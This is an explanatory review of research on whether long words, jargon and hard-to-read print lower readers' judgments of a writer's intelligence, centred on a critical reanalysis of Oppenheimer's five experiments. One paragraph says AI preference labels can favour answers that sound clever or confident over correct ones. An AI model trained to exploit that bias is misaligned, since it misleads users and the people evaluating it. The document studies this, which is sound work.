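# Plain and complex wording and how readers judge a writer's intelligence

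## What is varied in the text and what readers are asked to judge

Writers who want to seem clever often use longer words than they need. Since 2006, psychologists have tested whether this works by giving readers much the same content in plainer and more elaborate wording and asking what they think of the writer or the text. The best-known study found that long words made writers seem less intelligent, but some later studies, with other kinds of text and other questions, found the reverse. The question now also applies to AI systems, because developers train language models partly on people's choices between two answers, and people may choose or reject a jargon-laden or ornate answer for reasons that have little to do with its content.

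Deliberately complicated wording is common, at least among students. *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity* (Oppenheimer, 2006) reports a poll of 110 Stanford undergraduates in which 86.4% admitted to having used complicated language in an academic essay to make it sound more valid or intelligent. Nearly two-thirds said they used a thesaurus to do this. Style guides recommend short, common words instead. The experiments are useful because neither the students' habit nor the guides' advice shows what readers conclude about the writer.

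### Ways of making a text hard

Experimenters can make a text harder in several ways, and a result for one need not hold for another.

Researchers can swap words for longer or rarer ones, such as "investigate" for "explore". The added complexity is needless when a plainer word would mean the same thing. But Oppenheimer notes that a long word is sometimes more precise or concise, and that readers may then give the writer some credit for it.

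Jargon is specialist vocabulary, whether or not the reader or the task needs it. Its difficulty depends heavily on the reader. Statisticians, unlike most people, read "heteroscedastic" without pausing. Oppenheimer suggests that experts may even count the absence of jargon against a writer, because it could mark the writer as an outsider to the field.

A sentence can be hard to read without containing any unusual words. "The book that the man whom the dean met wrote is good" has twelve common one-syllable words, but most people will need to read it twice.

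Unlike the other manipulations, poor print, such as an awkward font or pale ink, makes a text harder to read without changing its words. It is therefore a clean test of whether difficulty itself affects how readers judge the writer. It gives less direct evidence about the effect of long words, because readers have less reason to blame the writer for bad print.

These changes to wording and print all lower processing fluency, the felt ease of reading or understanding something (the opposite is disfluency). In *Fluency shapes evaluations*, a review of this research, Winkielman, Jasko and Yoo (2025) distinguish perceptual fluency, the ease of recognising what one sees, from conceptual fluency, which concerns meaning and memory. Bad print mainly reduces perceptual fluency, while rare words, jargon and tangled sentences mainly reduce conceptual fluency. They add that people are more likely to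 notice, and then interpret, mental effort that is intense and prolonged. If so, a page of unfamiliar words should make readers wonder about the writer more than a slightly faint printout does.

### What readers judge

Perceived intelligence is a reader's rating of how intelligent the writer is. Oppenheimer collected it on a seven-point scale. Much of the apparent conflict between studies comes from confusing this rating with others that sound similar.

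Credibility is roughly whether the writer is worth believing on the subject, and trustworthiness is whether the writer is honest and means well. Researchers do not always distinguish the two. Winkielman and colleagues cite research in which people decide whom to trust based on competence, benevolence, predictability and integrity. Only competence is close to intelligence, so a reader can think a writer is brilliant and still not trust them. One study can therefore find that complex text makes a writer seem more intelligent, and another that plain text makes a writer seem more trustworthy, without contradiction.

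Rating the quality of a text is different from rating the writer's intelligence, because an intelligent person can write a bad essay. Agreement with the claim is also a separate judgment, since a reader may admire an argument but reject its conclusion. Decisions such as whether to admit an applicant combine several of these judgments, so it is hard to tell afterwards which of them the wording affected.

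Oppenheimer thought that wording might affect how likeable, sociable and trustworthy a writer seems, as well as how intelligent. He expected the direction of each effect to depend on how readers believe ease of reading relates to that trait. He did not test this.

### The Flesch-Kincaid formula and its limits

Researchers who want to say how much harder one text is than another often use a readability formula, a score computed from surface features such as sentence length and syllables per word. The Flesch-Kincaid formula gives its answer as a US school grade:

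grade = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

Word length here stands in for the difficulty of the words, and sentence length for the difficulty of the grammar, as *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods* (2025) explains.

The weights come from a US Navy study, *Derivation of New Readability Formulas*, in which Kincaid, Fishburne and colleagues (1975) gave 531 enlisted personnel a standard reading test. They also deleted every fifth word from 18 training manual passages and had the sailors fill in the gaps. A passage counted as grade 9, for example, if half the sailors who read at that level could restore at least 35% of the missing words. They then chose the weights that best predicted these grades from the counts of words, sentences and syllables.

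For a worked example, take a sentence opening from one of the graduate admissions essays that Oppenheimer used: "I want to explore the shape and the meaning of the novel". It has 12 words and 15 syllables. Treated as one sentence, it scores

0.39 × 12 + 11.8 × (15 / 12) − 15.59 = 4.68 + 14.75 − 15.59 = 3.84,

or about grade 3.8. Now lengthen four of the words: "I want to investigate the character and the connotation of the narrative". There are still 12 words, but 22 syllables:

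0.39 × 12 + 11.8 × (22 / 12) − 15.59 = 4.68 + 21.63 − 15.59 = 10.72,

or about grade 10.7. Seven extra syllables account for the whole rise of almost seven grades.

The second version is also worse in ways that don't affect the score, because the formula doesn't measure whether a word is apt or correctly used. A connotation is an association that a word carries, so "connotation" is the wrong word for what a novel means. "Narrative" is too broad, since it covers much more than novels.

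The grade-level formula doesn't measure word familiarity either. "Character" has three syllables but is easy to understand. Replacing "explore" in the plain version with the rare verb "limn" (to depict or outline) lowers the syllable count to 14 and the grade to 2.9. The tangled sentence about the dean scores 0.9, which is about a first-grade level.

Some readability formulas account better for how familiar words are. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, measured the reading level of AI answers by averaging Flesch-Kincaid with the Dale-Chall score, which depends partly on the share of words that are not on a list of words fourth-graders know. The Dale-Chall score would count "limn" as unfamiliar but would not detect the misuse of "connotation".

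Kincaid and colleagues say readability formulas are accurate to within one grade level at best, and some of their own results were off by much more. Sailors' scores on a gap-filling test put a passage on when to salute at grade 5.8, while the formula put it at 9.3. A passage on the construction of rope came out at grade 16.1 on the test and 11.8 by the formula. The saluting passage was presumably easier for sailors because they already knew the subject. The researchers suspected that, similarly, repeated technical terms make a manual score as harder than it is for readers who know the terms.

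Lowering a text's readability score also doesn't guarantee better understanding. Duffy and U'Ren (1982), in *The Role of Word Difficulty and Sentence Length in Text Comprehension*, rewrote eight passages from a reading test and gave them to Navy recruits in five experiments. Simpler vocabulary lowered the average grade level from 11.3 to 9.6, simpler sentences lowered it to 7.7, and both together lowered it to 5.5. These changes had no practical effect on comprehension, except that simpler vocabulary alone, which lowered the score least, helped weaker readers when they had to answer questions after the text was taken away.

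Readability measures agree moderately with people's impressions of difficulty. *Readability Reconsidered* (2025) compared several measures with human judgments on five datasets, using the absolute value of a rank correlation, which runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement). The correlation ranged from 0.15 to 0.58 for a Flesch grade-level formula and reached 0.73 at best for measures that use a language model. A difference of several grades between two versions of a text is therefore decent evidence that an experimenter changed the surface of the text as intended, but it is better to ask readers whether they found it harder.

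### Why the result was not obvious beforehand

There are good reasons to expect plain wording to make a writer seem more intelligent. According to Winkielman and colleagues, people usually rate things more highly when they are easy to process, partly because low effort is pleasant and partly because easy things tend to be familiar and predictable. For example, people like brand names more when they can pronounce them easily. A reader who has to rate a stranger's intelligence from a single page has little evidence, and Oppenheimer suggests that such a reader may rely on how easy the page was to read. He also expected needless complexity to lower ratings especially, because difficulty in reading has the most effect when it is unexpected.

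There are about equally good reasons to expect long words to make a writer seem more intelligent. Vocabulary size and intelligence are correlated. Oppenheimer cites a 1999 study by Pennebaker and King, who found that students who used a larger share of long words in their class assignments also had higher SAT scores and exam grades. Readers would therefore have some justification for taking long words as a sign of ability, though Pennebaker and King did not ask readers what they thought of the students. People also ordinarily assume, as the philosopher Paul Grice described, that others avoid obscurity when they can. A reader who assumes this and still finds a text hard to follow may decide that the ideas must be deep. And a reader who has struggled through a difficult page may want to believe that it was worth the trouble.

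Both accounts start from the same experience of difficulty but differ over how the reader interprets it, and that interpretation seems to be quite changeable. Winkielman and colleagues describe an experiment in which some participants had to recall four childhood events, which is easy, and others twelve, which is hard. The experimenters told some people that trouble remembering childhood means nothing bad happened in it. Among them, those who had struggled to recall twelve events rated their childhoods more favourably than those who had easily recalled four. The result reversed among people who were told that trouble remembering means something bad must have happened.

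Reading could work the same way. A reader may attribute an easy text to the writer's skill, or may decide that the writer is unintelligent. If so, whether long words impress may depend on what readers expect of that kind of text. People probably expect a dissertation to be harder to read than an admissions essay.

### One text or several

The design of an experiment can also change its result. In a between-subjects design, which Oppenheimer used, each reader sees only one version, and the researcher compares the average ratings of different groups. The advantage is that readers cannot see what was altered, but some people rate much more generously than others, so detecting a small effect takes many readers. In a within-subjects design, the same reader judges both versions, or a mixture of easy and hard texts. The researcher can then compare each reader's ratings with one another, but the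 difference in wording becomes easy to notice.

Wänke and Hansen (2015), in *Relative Processing Fluency*, argue that fluency, or ease of processing, affects judgment mostly when it changes or differs from what people expected. In one of their experiments, people rated statements in high-contrast print as more likely to be true than statements in low-contrast print, but only when the contrast differed from that of the statements just before. Similarly, repeated statements seemed more true when they were mixed with new ones, but not when they appeared without new ones.

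Wänke and Hansen's evidence gives a reason to be careful about applying results from single texts to side-by-side comparisons. A reader who has both versions gets a sharper contrast and can also see that the long words add nothing. However, their evidence concerns print, repetition and recall more than vocabulary, and they do not claim that the absolute level of ease is irrelevant.

Raters (people who score or compare answers) usually judge AI answers side by side. They see two answers to the same prompt and label the one they prefer. Developers favour these comparisons because they are often easier to collect and more reliable than numerical scores, as *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) notes. They use the labels to train a reward model, which scores any answer, and then use its scores to train another model. In the standard version, a larger gap between two answers'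 scores means that the higher-scoring one is more likely to be preferred. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the reward model a proxy and warns against reading its score as an absolute measurement. People make the labels under instructions and time pressure, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a rater may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. A label alone doesn't show whether the rater chose an answer because it was correct or because it sounded clever.

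## Oppenheimer's five experiments on long words and hard-to-read print

Oppenheimer asked students whether they had ever complicated an essay to sound cleverer, and 86.4% admitted that they had. A single essay was enough for a yes, so the figure shows very little about how often they did it.

Oppenheimer ran five experiments to test whether using long words makes a writer seem more intelligent. In three of them he varied the wording of a text. In the other two he kept the words the same and made the print hard to read. The participants were all Stanford undergraduates, and each read one version of one text. Most of them got the text in a packet of unrelated one-page questionnaires, which they had a week to complete. Except for a yes-or-no admissions decision, they gave their answers on scales from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("very").

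### Longer words in admissions essays

For Experiment 1, Oppenheimer downloaded six personal statements by applicants to graduate programmes in English literature and took an excerpt of 138 to 253 words from each. He made a "highly complex" version of each excerpt by replacing every noun, verb and adjective with its longest synonym in the Microsoft Word 2000 thesaurus. He left a word alone if it was already longer than every synonym, or if no synonym had the right sense. For a "moderately complex" version, he replaced only every third eligible word. The fixed rule stopped him from choosing, even unintentionally, words that would favour his hypothesis.

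Oppenheimer gave 71 students one excerpt each and told them it came from an application to Stanford's English department. The students decided whether to accept the applicant and rated their confidence in the decision. Oppenheimer counted an acceptance as +1 and a rejection as −1 and multiplied this by the confidence rating, so scores could run from −7 for a fully confident rejection to 7 for a fully confident acceptance. He discarded one student's data because of an illegible answer.

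The original essays averaged 0.67, the moderately complex ones −0.17 and the highly complex ones −2.1. On average, readers of the originals were close to undecided, while readers of the most complex versions leaned towards rejection. The students also found the altered essays harder to understand. The average difficulty ratings were 2.9 for the originals, 4.0 for the moderately complex versions and 4.3 for the highly complex ones.

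Oppenheimer reports that complexity hurt good and bad essays alike, but the experiment was too small to establish this. It used six essays in three versions each, which makes 18 texts, so each text had about four readers.

A more serious problem is that many of the substituted words were wrong as well as long. The paper's appendix contains other examples besides the misuse of "connotation" and "narrative". One applicant originally wanted to "know literature well". In the highly complex version the applicant wants to "recognize literature satisfactorily", which sounds like only being able to identify it. Another applicant hoped to become "a more solid citizen" and now yearns to "develop into a firmer substantial citizen", and this applicant's "fellow students" became "associate scholars". "I anticipate to go through" is ungrammatical, and the "it" in "I will combine it with novel perspectives"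 refers to nothing. The rule also didn't always produce longer words. In one essay "different" became "numerous", which is a letter shorter and means something else.

An English department would have good reason to reject someone who writes like this, even if long words did no harm in themselves. Oppenheimer concedes that some replacements may have been "slightly out of context", which understates the problem. Experiment 1 is decent evidence that using a thesaurus mechanically makes an applicant look worse, and some students probably do use one that way. It doesn't show how readers would judge an applicant who used long words correctly.

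### Two translations of Descartes

In Experiment 2, Oppenheimer used two published translations of the same passage instead of substituting words. He chose English versions of the first paragraph of Descartes's Fourth Meditation that differed in complexity. Tweyman's translation has 82 words and Heffernan's has 98. Two independent judges thought Heffernan's was considerably more complex.

Thirty-nine students read one of the two translations and rated the author's intelligence. Oppenheimer told half of them that the author was Descartes, whom they had all read in a compulsory humanities course, and told the rest the author was anonymous. He wanted to know whether complex wording would help a writer readers already thought was brilliant.

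Readers who thought they were reading Descartes rated his intelligence 6.5 with the simpler translation and 5.6 with the more complex one. When the author was anonymous, the ratings were 4.7 and 4.0. Descartes's name raised ratings by about 1.7 points on average, roughly twice as much as the simpler translation did. Oppenheimer found no sign that the name changed the effect of complexity, but with about ten readers in each of the four groups, he could have detected only a very large difference. The rating for the simpler version of Descartes also had little room to go higher on the scale.

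Although the paper is about long words, the harder translation in Experiment 2 has slightly shorter ones. In the passages printed in the appendix, Heffernan's words average 4.3 letters and Tweyman's 4.6. Tweyman uses "respecting", "principal" and "endeavor". Heffernan's version is hard because of its grammar. He writes "against what were to be cautioned and what were to be done", while Tweyman writes "what must be done or avoided". Experiment 2 is therefore evidence about tangled sentences, like the one about the dean and the book, and provides almost none about vocabulary.

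Experiment 2 only partly answers the objection to Experiment 1. The harder translation wasn't altered with a thesaurus, but it is still worse English. Oppenheimer similarly notes that a less skilled translator might write a less readable text for reasons unrelated to complex words.

### A dissertation abstract with shorter words

Oppenheimer used Experiment 3 to answer the objection about wrong words. He reasoned that if replacing words by rule spoils a text, it should do so even when the new words are shorter. But if difficulty lowers the ratings, shorter words should raise them.

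Oppenheimer examined 25 randomly chosen abstracts of Stanford sociology dissertations and picked the one with the highest proportion of words of nine letters or more. He replaced each of these long words in its first two paragraphs, 144 words in all, with the second-shortest entry in the thesaurus, with the same exceptions as before. Eighty-five students read either the original or the simplified version. Thirty-five did so in a laboratory session, and he recruited the other 50 outside dining halls.

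Readers of the simplified version rated the author's intelligence at 4.80, compared with 4.26 for the original. They also found the text easier to understand, though still not easy, with an average difficulty rating of 4.9 compared with 5.6.

This is the paper's best evidence against the idea that clumsy replacement explains all the results, because here the text with the replacements did better. But the replacements also changed the meaning. "Institutional development" became "societal advance", and "institutionalist perspectives" became "social institution views". The excerpt in the appendix ends with a promise to advance issues within "institutional theory", which became "social theory" in the simplified version. Institutional theory is a particular approach to studying how rules and customs shape organisations, while social theory covers most general thinking about society. The simplified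 version therefore seems to contribute to a much larger field, which may have impressed some readers.

The example also fits the definition of needless complexity poorly, because "social" and "institutional" have different meanings. Oppenheimer removed some jargon that the dissertation needed.

Replacing words with short synonyms, as in Experiment 3, will usually do less damage than replacing them with the longest ones, as in Experiment 1. Short synonyms are often common words with broad meanings, so they fit passably in many sentences. The longest synonym in a thesaurus is more likely to be a specialised word that fits only a few. Experiment 3 shows that replacing words by rule doesn't always lower ratings, but the particular replacements in Experiment 1 could still have lowered them.

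### How strong the wording results are

Oppenheimer calls the effect of needless complexity "extremely robust". His printed statistics support something weaker.

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the thing that the experimenter varied had no effect. By convention, psychologists call a result significant when p is below 0.05. For most results Oppenheimer gives only this threshold and not the exact value, but anyone can work out the value from the test statistics that he prints. For an F-test, which compares the averages of several groups, the calculation is easy when there are three groups:

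p = (1 + 2F/d)^(−d/2)

Here d is the number of "degrees of freedom" left for error, which is a little smaller than the number of readers. For the admission scores in Experiment 1, Oppenheimer prints F = 2.46 and d = 70. This gives

p = (1 + 4.92/70)^(−35) = 0.093,

although the paper has p < 0.05. F would have had to be about 3.13 to reach that threshold. (The proper value of d for 70 readers in three groups is 67, but using it makes no practical difference.)

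The table gives recomputed values for the main comparisons in the three wording experiments. Oppenheimer reported p < 0.05 for each comparison.

| Experiment | Comparison | Statistic | Recomputed p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Difficulty, three versions | F(2, 68) = 4.46 | 0.015 |
| 1 | Admission score, three versions | F(2, 70) = 2.46 | 0.093 |
| 1 | Admission score, linear trend | r(69) = −0.24 | 0.044 |
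| 1 | Admission score, six essays | F(5, 70) = 2.2 | about 0.06 |
| 2 | Difficulty, two translations | t(37) = 1.77 | 0.085 |
| 2 | Intelligence, two translations | F(1, 39) = 3.65 | 0.063 |
| 2 | Intelligence, Descartes or anonymous | F(1, 39) = 17.36 | below 0.001 |
| 3 | Difficulty, two versions | t(83) = 2.327 | 0.022 |
| 3 | Intelligence, two versions | t(83) = 1.988 | 0.050 |

The linear trend in Experiment 1 does reach the 0.05 level. The three-group F-test tests whether the averages differ at all, while the correlation of −0.24 tests whether scores fall as complexity rises, which is closer to what Oppenheimer wanted to know. The trend also accounts for nearly all of the variation between the groups. But the effect is small, with complexity explaining about 6% of the variation in admission scores, and Oppenheimer says in a footnote that the moderately complex group did not differ reliably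 from either of the others.

The recomputed p-values are two-tailed, so they count surprisingly large differences in either direction. A one-tailed test counts only differences in the direction the researcher predicted, which halves the p-value of a t-test. Every value in the table that exceeds 0.05 would fall below it if halved, so Oppenheimer may have halved them throughout, though he doesn't say so for these experiments. Halving makes no sense for an F-test with three or six groups, which has no single direction to predict. It is hard to justify for the other tests too, because Oppenheimer himself gives good reasons why long words might make a writer look more intelligent. He would surely have reported a large effect in that direction as a real finding.

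The effect may still be real. The harder version did worse in all three experiments, and three weak results in the same direction are better evidence than one. A standard way to combine them is to convert each p-value into a z-score, add the scores and divide by the square root of the number of experiments. With the trend from Experiment 1 and the intelligence ratings from Experiments 2 and 3, this gives z = 3.4, or p of about 0.001. The calculation assumes that Oppenheimer didn't leave out experiments with the opposite result. Readers can't check this, because psychologists rarely registered their plans in advance in 2006.

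The combined figure also covers three different changes to a text: long words that were often misused, tangled grammar, and the removal of sociological jargon. It supports the claim that readers tend to think less of the writer of a harder text, at least for texts like these. The evidence that this happens when long words are used correctly comes mostly from Experiment 3, which used one abstract and had a p-value of 0.050.

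### Whether difficulty explains the lower ratings

Oppenheimer proposes that long words reduce processing fluency and that readers judge the writer less favorably because of the extra effort. He first tested this with mediation analysis, which estimates how far one thing affects another through a third, called the mediator. Here the wording is the cause, the reader's rating of difficulty is the mediator, and the judgment of the writer is the outcome.

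Schuler, Coffman and colleagues (2024), in *Practical challenges in mediation analysis*, describe the traditional procedure. The researcher first checks that the cause predicts both the outcome and the mediator, then predicts the outcome from the cause and the mediator together. If the cause affects the outcome through the mediator, the mediator should still predict the outcome, and the link between cause and outcome should shrink.

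When Oppenheimer held difficulty constant, the correlation between complexity and admission score in Experiment 1 shrank from −0.24 to −0.14, and the correlation between complexity and perceived intelligence in Experiment 2 shrank from −0.30 to −0.24. In Experiment 3 the correlation with perceived intelligence barely changed, from −0.213 to −0.196, so readers' ratings of difficulty explain very little of their preference for the simplified abstract.

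The Sobel test asks whether the part of the effect that runs through the mediator is larger than chance would produce. Let *a* be the effect of wording on difficulty and *b* the effect of difficulty on the judgment with wording held constant. The indirect effect is *a* times *b*. If *s_a* and *s_b* are the standard errors of the two estimates (a measure of their uncertainty), then

z = ab / √(b²s_a² + a²s_b²)

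and a value beyond 1.96 in either direction is significant at the usual level. Oppenheimer reports z = 2.1 for Experiment 1, 1.2 for Experiment 2 and 0.75 for Experiment 3. By his own figures, then, only Experiment 1 passes.

Even 2.1 looks too high. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by *s_a* times *s_b* gives an equivalent version,

z = t_a t_b / √(t_a² + t_b²),

where each *t* is an effect divided by its standard error. One can get both from the correlations in the paper. Complexity correlated 0.32 with difficulty, which gives a *t* of about 2.81. Difficulty correlated −0.25 with the admission score when Oppenheimer held complexity constant, which gives about 2.13, ignoring the minus sign. So

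z = (2.81 × 2.13) / √(2.81² + 2.13²) = 1.70,

and p is about 0.09. Oppenheimer rounded the correlations to two decimal places, but undoing the rounding could raise z only to about 1.73.

However, Oppenheimer points out that the Sobel test is conservative, meaning that it can miss real effects. Loeys, Moerkerke and Vansteelandt (2015), in *A cautionary note on the power of the test*, explain that it treats the product of two estimates as normally distributed when it isn't, and that resampling methods do better. The test's failure to find an effect in Experiments 2 and 3 therefore doesn't show that difficulty plays no part.

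The main weakness would remain even with a better test, because Oppenheimer could randomly assign the wording but not how difficult each reader found it. Loeys and colleagues warn that if something unmeasured affects both the mediator (here, perceived difficulty) and the outcome, the analysis can show a mediated effect even when the mediator has no effect on the outcome. The wrong words in Experiment 1 are an example. "A firmer substantial citizen" is hard to understand and also makes the applicant look inept. Readers who noticed more of these mistakes would probably have given higher difficulty ratings and lower admission scores, even if they didn't mind the effort of reading.

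The order of the questions is another problem. Oppenheimer asked readers how difficult the passage was after they had judged the writer, and someone who has just rejected an applicant may be more inclined to call the essay hard to follow. Schuler and colleagues say researchers should measure the mediator, here the difficulty of the passage, before the outcome, because a cause has to come before its effect.

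The group averages in Experiment 1 don't fit the difficulty explanation especially well either. Replacing a third of the eligible words raised the difficulty rating by 1.1 points, and replacing the rest added only another 0.3. The admission score, however, fell by 0.8 at the first step and 1.9 at the second. If difficulty alone lowered the scores, most of the fall should have come at the first step. An accumulation of wrong words would explain the pattern better, although with such small groups it could also be chance.

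### A hard font and a printer low on toner

In Experiment 4, Oppenheimer varied the print instead of the wording, which avoided the problem of substituting words that don't fit. He printed the original version of the best essay from Experiment 1 in either ordinary Times New Roman or italic Juice ITC, a decorative font that is hard to read. Fifty-one students read it in one of the two fonts and rated the author's intelligence.

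An applicant who chooses a silly font may deserve a lower rating, so Oppenheimer printed the instructions and rating scales in the same font as the essay to keep readers from thinking the applicant had chosen it. All five participants he interviewed afterwards thought the experimenter had chosen the font.

Readers rated the author's intelligence at 4.50 when the text was in Times New Roman and 4.04 when it was in Juice ITC. Here Oppenheimer does label the test as one-tailed, which gives a p-value of 0.049, compared with 0.097 for a two-tailed test. He doesn't report asking readers how hard they found the text, so the experiment also lacks a direct check that the font made it harder to read. The result is in the direction his theory predicts, but it isn't strong evidence.

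Experiment 5 tested the prediction that an obvious fault in the printing would make readers too generous to the writer. People sometimes notice that something feels hard or easy for an irrelevant reason and try to correct for it. Oppenheimer had studied this in 2004 with surnames. People usually judge how common a surname is partly by how easily it comes to mind. When a name was familiar for an obvious and irrelevant reason, such as belonging to a famous person, they stopped relying on that ease and tended to overcorrect, rating the name as rarer. The prediction for Experiment 5 assumed that readers would overcorrect for bad printing in the same way.

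To create such a fault, Oppenheimer waited until his department's printer was low on toner, then printed one of the original admissions essays, chosen at random. Some students read this pale, streaky copy, and others read a normal copy of the same essay. As in Experiment 1, the 27 readers decided whether to admit the applicant. They also rated the author's intelligence.

Readers of the faint copies rated the author's intelligence at 5.0 on average, compared with 4.0 among readers of the clean copies. The average admission score was 2.0 for the faint copies, which leans towards acceptance, and −1.8 for the clean copies, which leans towards rejection. Both differences are significant in a two-tailed test (p = 0.012 for intelligence and 0.041 for admission).

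This is the only one of Oppenheimer's comparisons of harder and easier versions in which the difference in perceived intelligence clearly passes the usual threshold for significance, and the harder version scored higher. With 13 or 14 people in a group, only a very large difference can reach significance, so the size of this effect is probably an overestimate.

If the reversal is real, it rules out the explanation that a hard-to-read page lowers all ratings simply by putting readers in a bad mood. Oppenheimer notes that a bad mood would have lowered the ratings for the faint copies too. So how readers interpret the difficulty must matter, much as it did for the people who struggled to recall twelve events from their childhoods.

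But the two print experiments are harder to reconcile than Oppenheimer suggests. According to him, readers failed to correct for the odd font because it was not obviously irrelevant, and overcorrected for the low toner because it obviously was. Yet the interviewed readers in Experiment 4 knew that the applicant hadn't chosen the font. Oppenheimer acknowledges in a footnote that how obvious a cause must be depends on the situation, such as time pressure and how carefully people are thinking. This is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because lower ratings can be explained by saying the cause wasn't obvious enough, and higher ratings by saying it was. To test the theory properly, an experimenter would have to measure how obvious the cause was separately from the ratings, and preferably vary it within one experiment.

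The print experiments show at most that difficulty in reading can affect what readers think of a writer. With long words, readers can also react to other things, such as apparent pretentiousness or a misused word.

Oppenheimer accepts that something besides fluency must affect readers' judgments, partly because the mediation results varied so much between Experiments 1 and 3, which used similar methods. He suggests that readers' views of the writer's intentions and their expectations of the kind of text may matter. A reader who thinks that sociology abstracts are always hard to read can blame the genre instead of the writer, although this evidently didn't help the abstract in Experiment 3 much.

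### Limits and replication

Oppenheimer's claims are narrower than the popular lesson that big words make you look stupid. His participants were well educated and motivated, so they could probably understand the complicated vocabulary and see how little it added. He doubts that everyone would react the same way. A reader who doesn't know the words may not be able to tell whether they are needed. He also studied only written text, so the results may not apply to speech.

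Oppenheimer's conclusions concern only unnecessary long words. He also suggests that the pattern might reverse if an experimenter first led readers to believe that hard texts tend to come from intelligent people. It is therefore less surprising that *From complexity to clarity*, a later study of simplified science summaries, found the opposite result for perceived intelligence.

The experiments are also limited by how few texts they used. Experiment 1 used six essays, but Experiment 2 compared one pair of translations, and each of the others used a single passage. Adding readers to Experiment 3 would give a more precise estimate of how people react to that abstract, but wouldn't show whether they react the same way to others. Oppenheimer also chose that abstract because it had the most long words of the 25, so a typical one would have fewer to simplify.

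No one seems to have published a direct replication of any of the five experiments, meaning a new study that repeats the original materials and procedure as closely as possible. FORRT, an organisation that promotes open and reproducible research, keeps an atlas of replication attempts. Its list for *Applied Cognitive Psychology*, the journal that published Oppenheimer's paper, contains 11 studies, and his is not one of them. The atlas covers more than 4,400 findings across many fields, but FORRT warns in *Has this study been replicated?* that coverage is incomplete, so the atlas may be missing a replication of his work.

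Research on handwriting offers some indirect support for the font result. Greifeneder, Zelt and colleagues (2012), in *Towards a better understanding of the legibility bias in performance assessments*, describe a consistent bias toward evaluating legible handwriting more favorably than less legible handwriting. This isn't a replication of Experiment 4, because people are responsible for their own handwriting and a reader may take a scrawl as a sign of carelessness. Oppenheimer tried to prevent that inference by printing the whole questionnaire in one font.

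A direct replication would be inexpensive, but it would need more readers than Oppenheimer had. If the true effect in Experiment 3 is as large as the one he observed, an experiment of the same size would reach p < 0.05 only about half the time. To have an 80% chance, a researcher would need about 165 readers instead of 85, or about 140 instead of 51 for the font experiment. If the true effects are smaller than the published ones, as often happens with results this close to the threshold, both numbers would have to be higher.

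## Studies in which harder prose was rated higher

Oppenheimer suggested his results might reverse for readers who believe hard texts tend to come from intelligent people. Readers of academic prose may well believe this, and researchers have sometimes found that these readers rate harder versions higher. But the researchers mostly asked about the quality of a text or of the research behind it, rather than the writer's intelligence, and few changed only the vocabulary.

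### Texts that readers expect to be hard

People expect some kinds of writing to be difficult, and may think less of an easy text of that kind. Galak and Nelson (2011), in *The virtues of opaque prose*, tested this in three studies in which people judged the quality of a text. They varied how hard it felt to read through the font or through facial feedback, which usually means having people hold an expression that goes with effort, such as a furrowed brow. Readers thought the text came from either a source meant to inform or one meant to entertain.

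Readers rated hard-to-read text higher in quality when they thought it came from an informative source. The difficulty came from the print or the reader's own facial expression, so long words and jargon can't explain the higher ratings.

However, this comparison is between two sources, so it doesn't show that hard text was rated higher than easy text. To use invented numbers, easy text might score 5.0 from either source, while hard text scores 4.8 from the informative source and 4.0 from the entertaining one. Readers would then penalize difficulty less in the informative source, but they would still prefer easy text from both.

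Oppenheimer found that readers judged an applicant slightly less intelligent when he printed the admissions essay in a hard-to-read font. This doesn't contradict Galak and Nelson, because they asked about the text rather than the writer, and because readers have little reason to expect an admissions essay to be hard to read.

Winkielman and colleagues explain such reversals by naive theories, their term for people's everyday beliefs about what mental effort indicates. A favourable interpretation of the effort can outweigh its unpleasantness. For example, consumers sometimes think a product is less valuable when its advertisement is in an easy-to-read font, presumably because ease makes the product seem common. Similarly, a reader who believes that serious ideas are hard to follow can take a difficult article as a sign of serious ideas. The same reader would probably think a difficult comic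 story had failed.

People may differ a lot in these beliefs. Winkielman and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants chose between money, which took no effort to get, and a mug that they had to climb stairs to get. More stairs made the mug more valuable to some people and less valuable to others. For the rest, a little climbing raised its value and a lot lowered it, or the reverse. Winkielman and colleagues expect the main conclusions to also apply to mental effort. If they do, a small average difference between an easy and a hard text could hide two groups of readers with strong and opposite reactions.

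The same review says that readers' goals also matter. People who want a definite answer prefer ease, while people in an exploratory mood may enjoy something ambiguous. But beliefs about what difficulty means explain Galak and Nelson's result better than goals do. Goals alone would predict the opposite result, because people reading for information have the most reason to want an easy text, and people reading for pleasure have more reason to enjoy a puzzle.

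### Journal prestige and reading difficulty

Thirty years earlier, Armstrong's *Unintelligible Management Research and Academic Prestige* (1980) had proposed a less flattering reason why academics might admire obscure writing. Armstrong called it the Dr. Fox hypothesis, after an experiment in which an actor with an invented biography lectured on "Mathematical Game Theory as Applied to Physician Education". The talk was nonsense, but none of the 55 psychiatrists, social workers, educators and other professionals who heard it noticed. Armstrong reasoned that people who get nothing from a paper in their own field will want to justify the time they spent, and may do so by deciding that the paper must be very advanced.

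The lecture gives this idea little support. No comparable audience heard an intelligible talk, so the ratings have no baseline. The audience also described the lecture as clear, so they had no feeling of difficulty to justify.

Armstrong first tested the hypothesis by comparing the prestige of ten management journals with how hard they were to read. He took the readability scores from an earlier analysis that used the Flesch Reading Ease formula, in which a higher score means an easier text, unlike in Flesch-Kincaid. For prestige, he asked 20 academics, 11 of them at his own university, to rank or rate the journals. The most prestigious journal, *Administrative Science Quarterly*, was the hardest to read, with a score of 20.2, and the least prestigious, *Supervisory Management*, was the easiest, with 54.3. Across all ten journals, the correlation between difficulty and prestige was 0.67.

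With only ten journals, the estimate is imprecise, and the 95% confidence interval for this correlation runs from about 0.07 to 0.91. Much of the correlation also comes from the two journals at the extremes. When I recalculated it from the published scores, it fell to 0.48 without *Supervisory Management* and to 0.21 when *Administrative Science Quarterly* was also removed. Judging by their titles, *Supervisory Management* is for people who supervise staff and *Administrative Science Quarterly* is for researchers. A journal's readership could affect both its style and its prestige among professors, so the two could be correlated even if the style doesn't impress professors. Armstrong raised the similar possibility that prestigious journals deal with more difficult issues.

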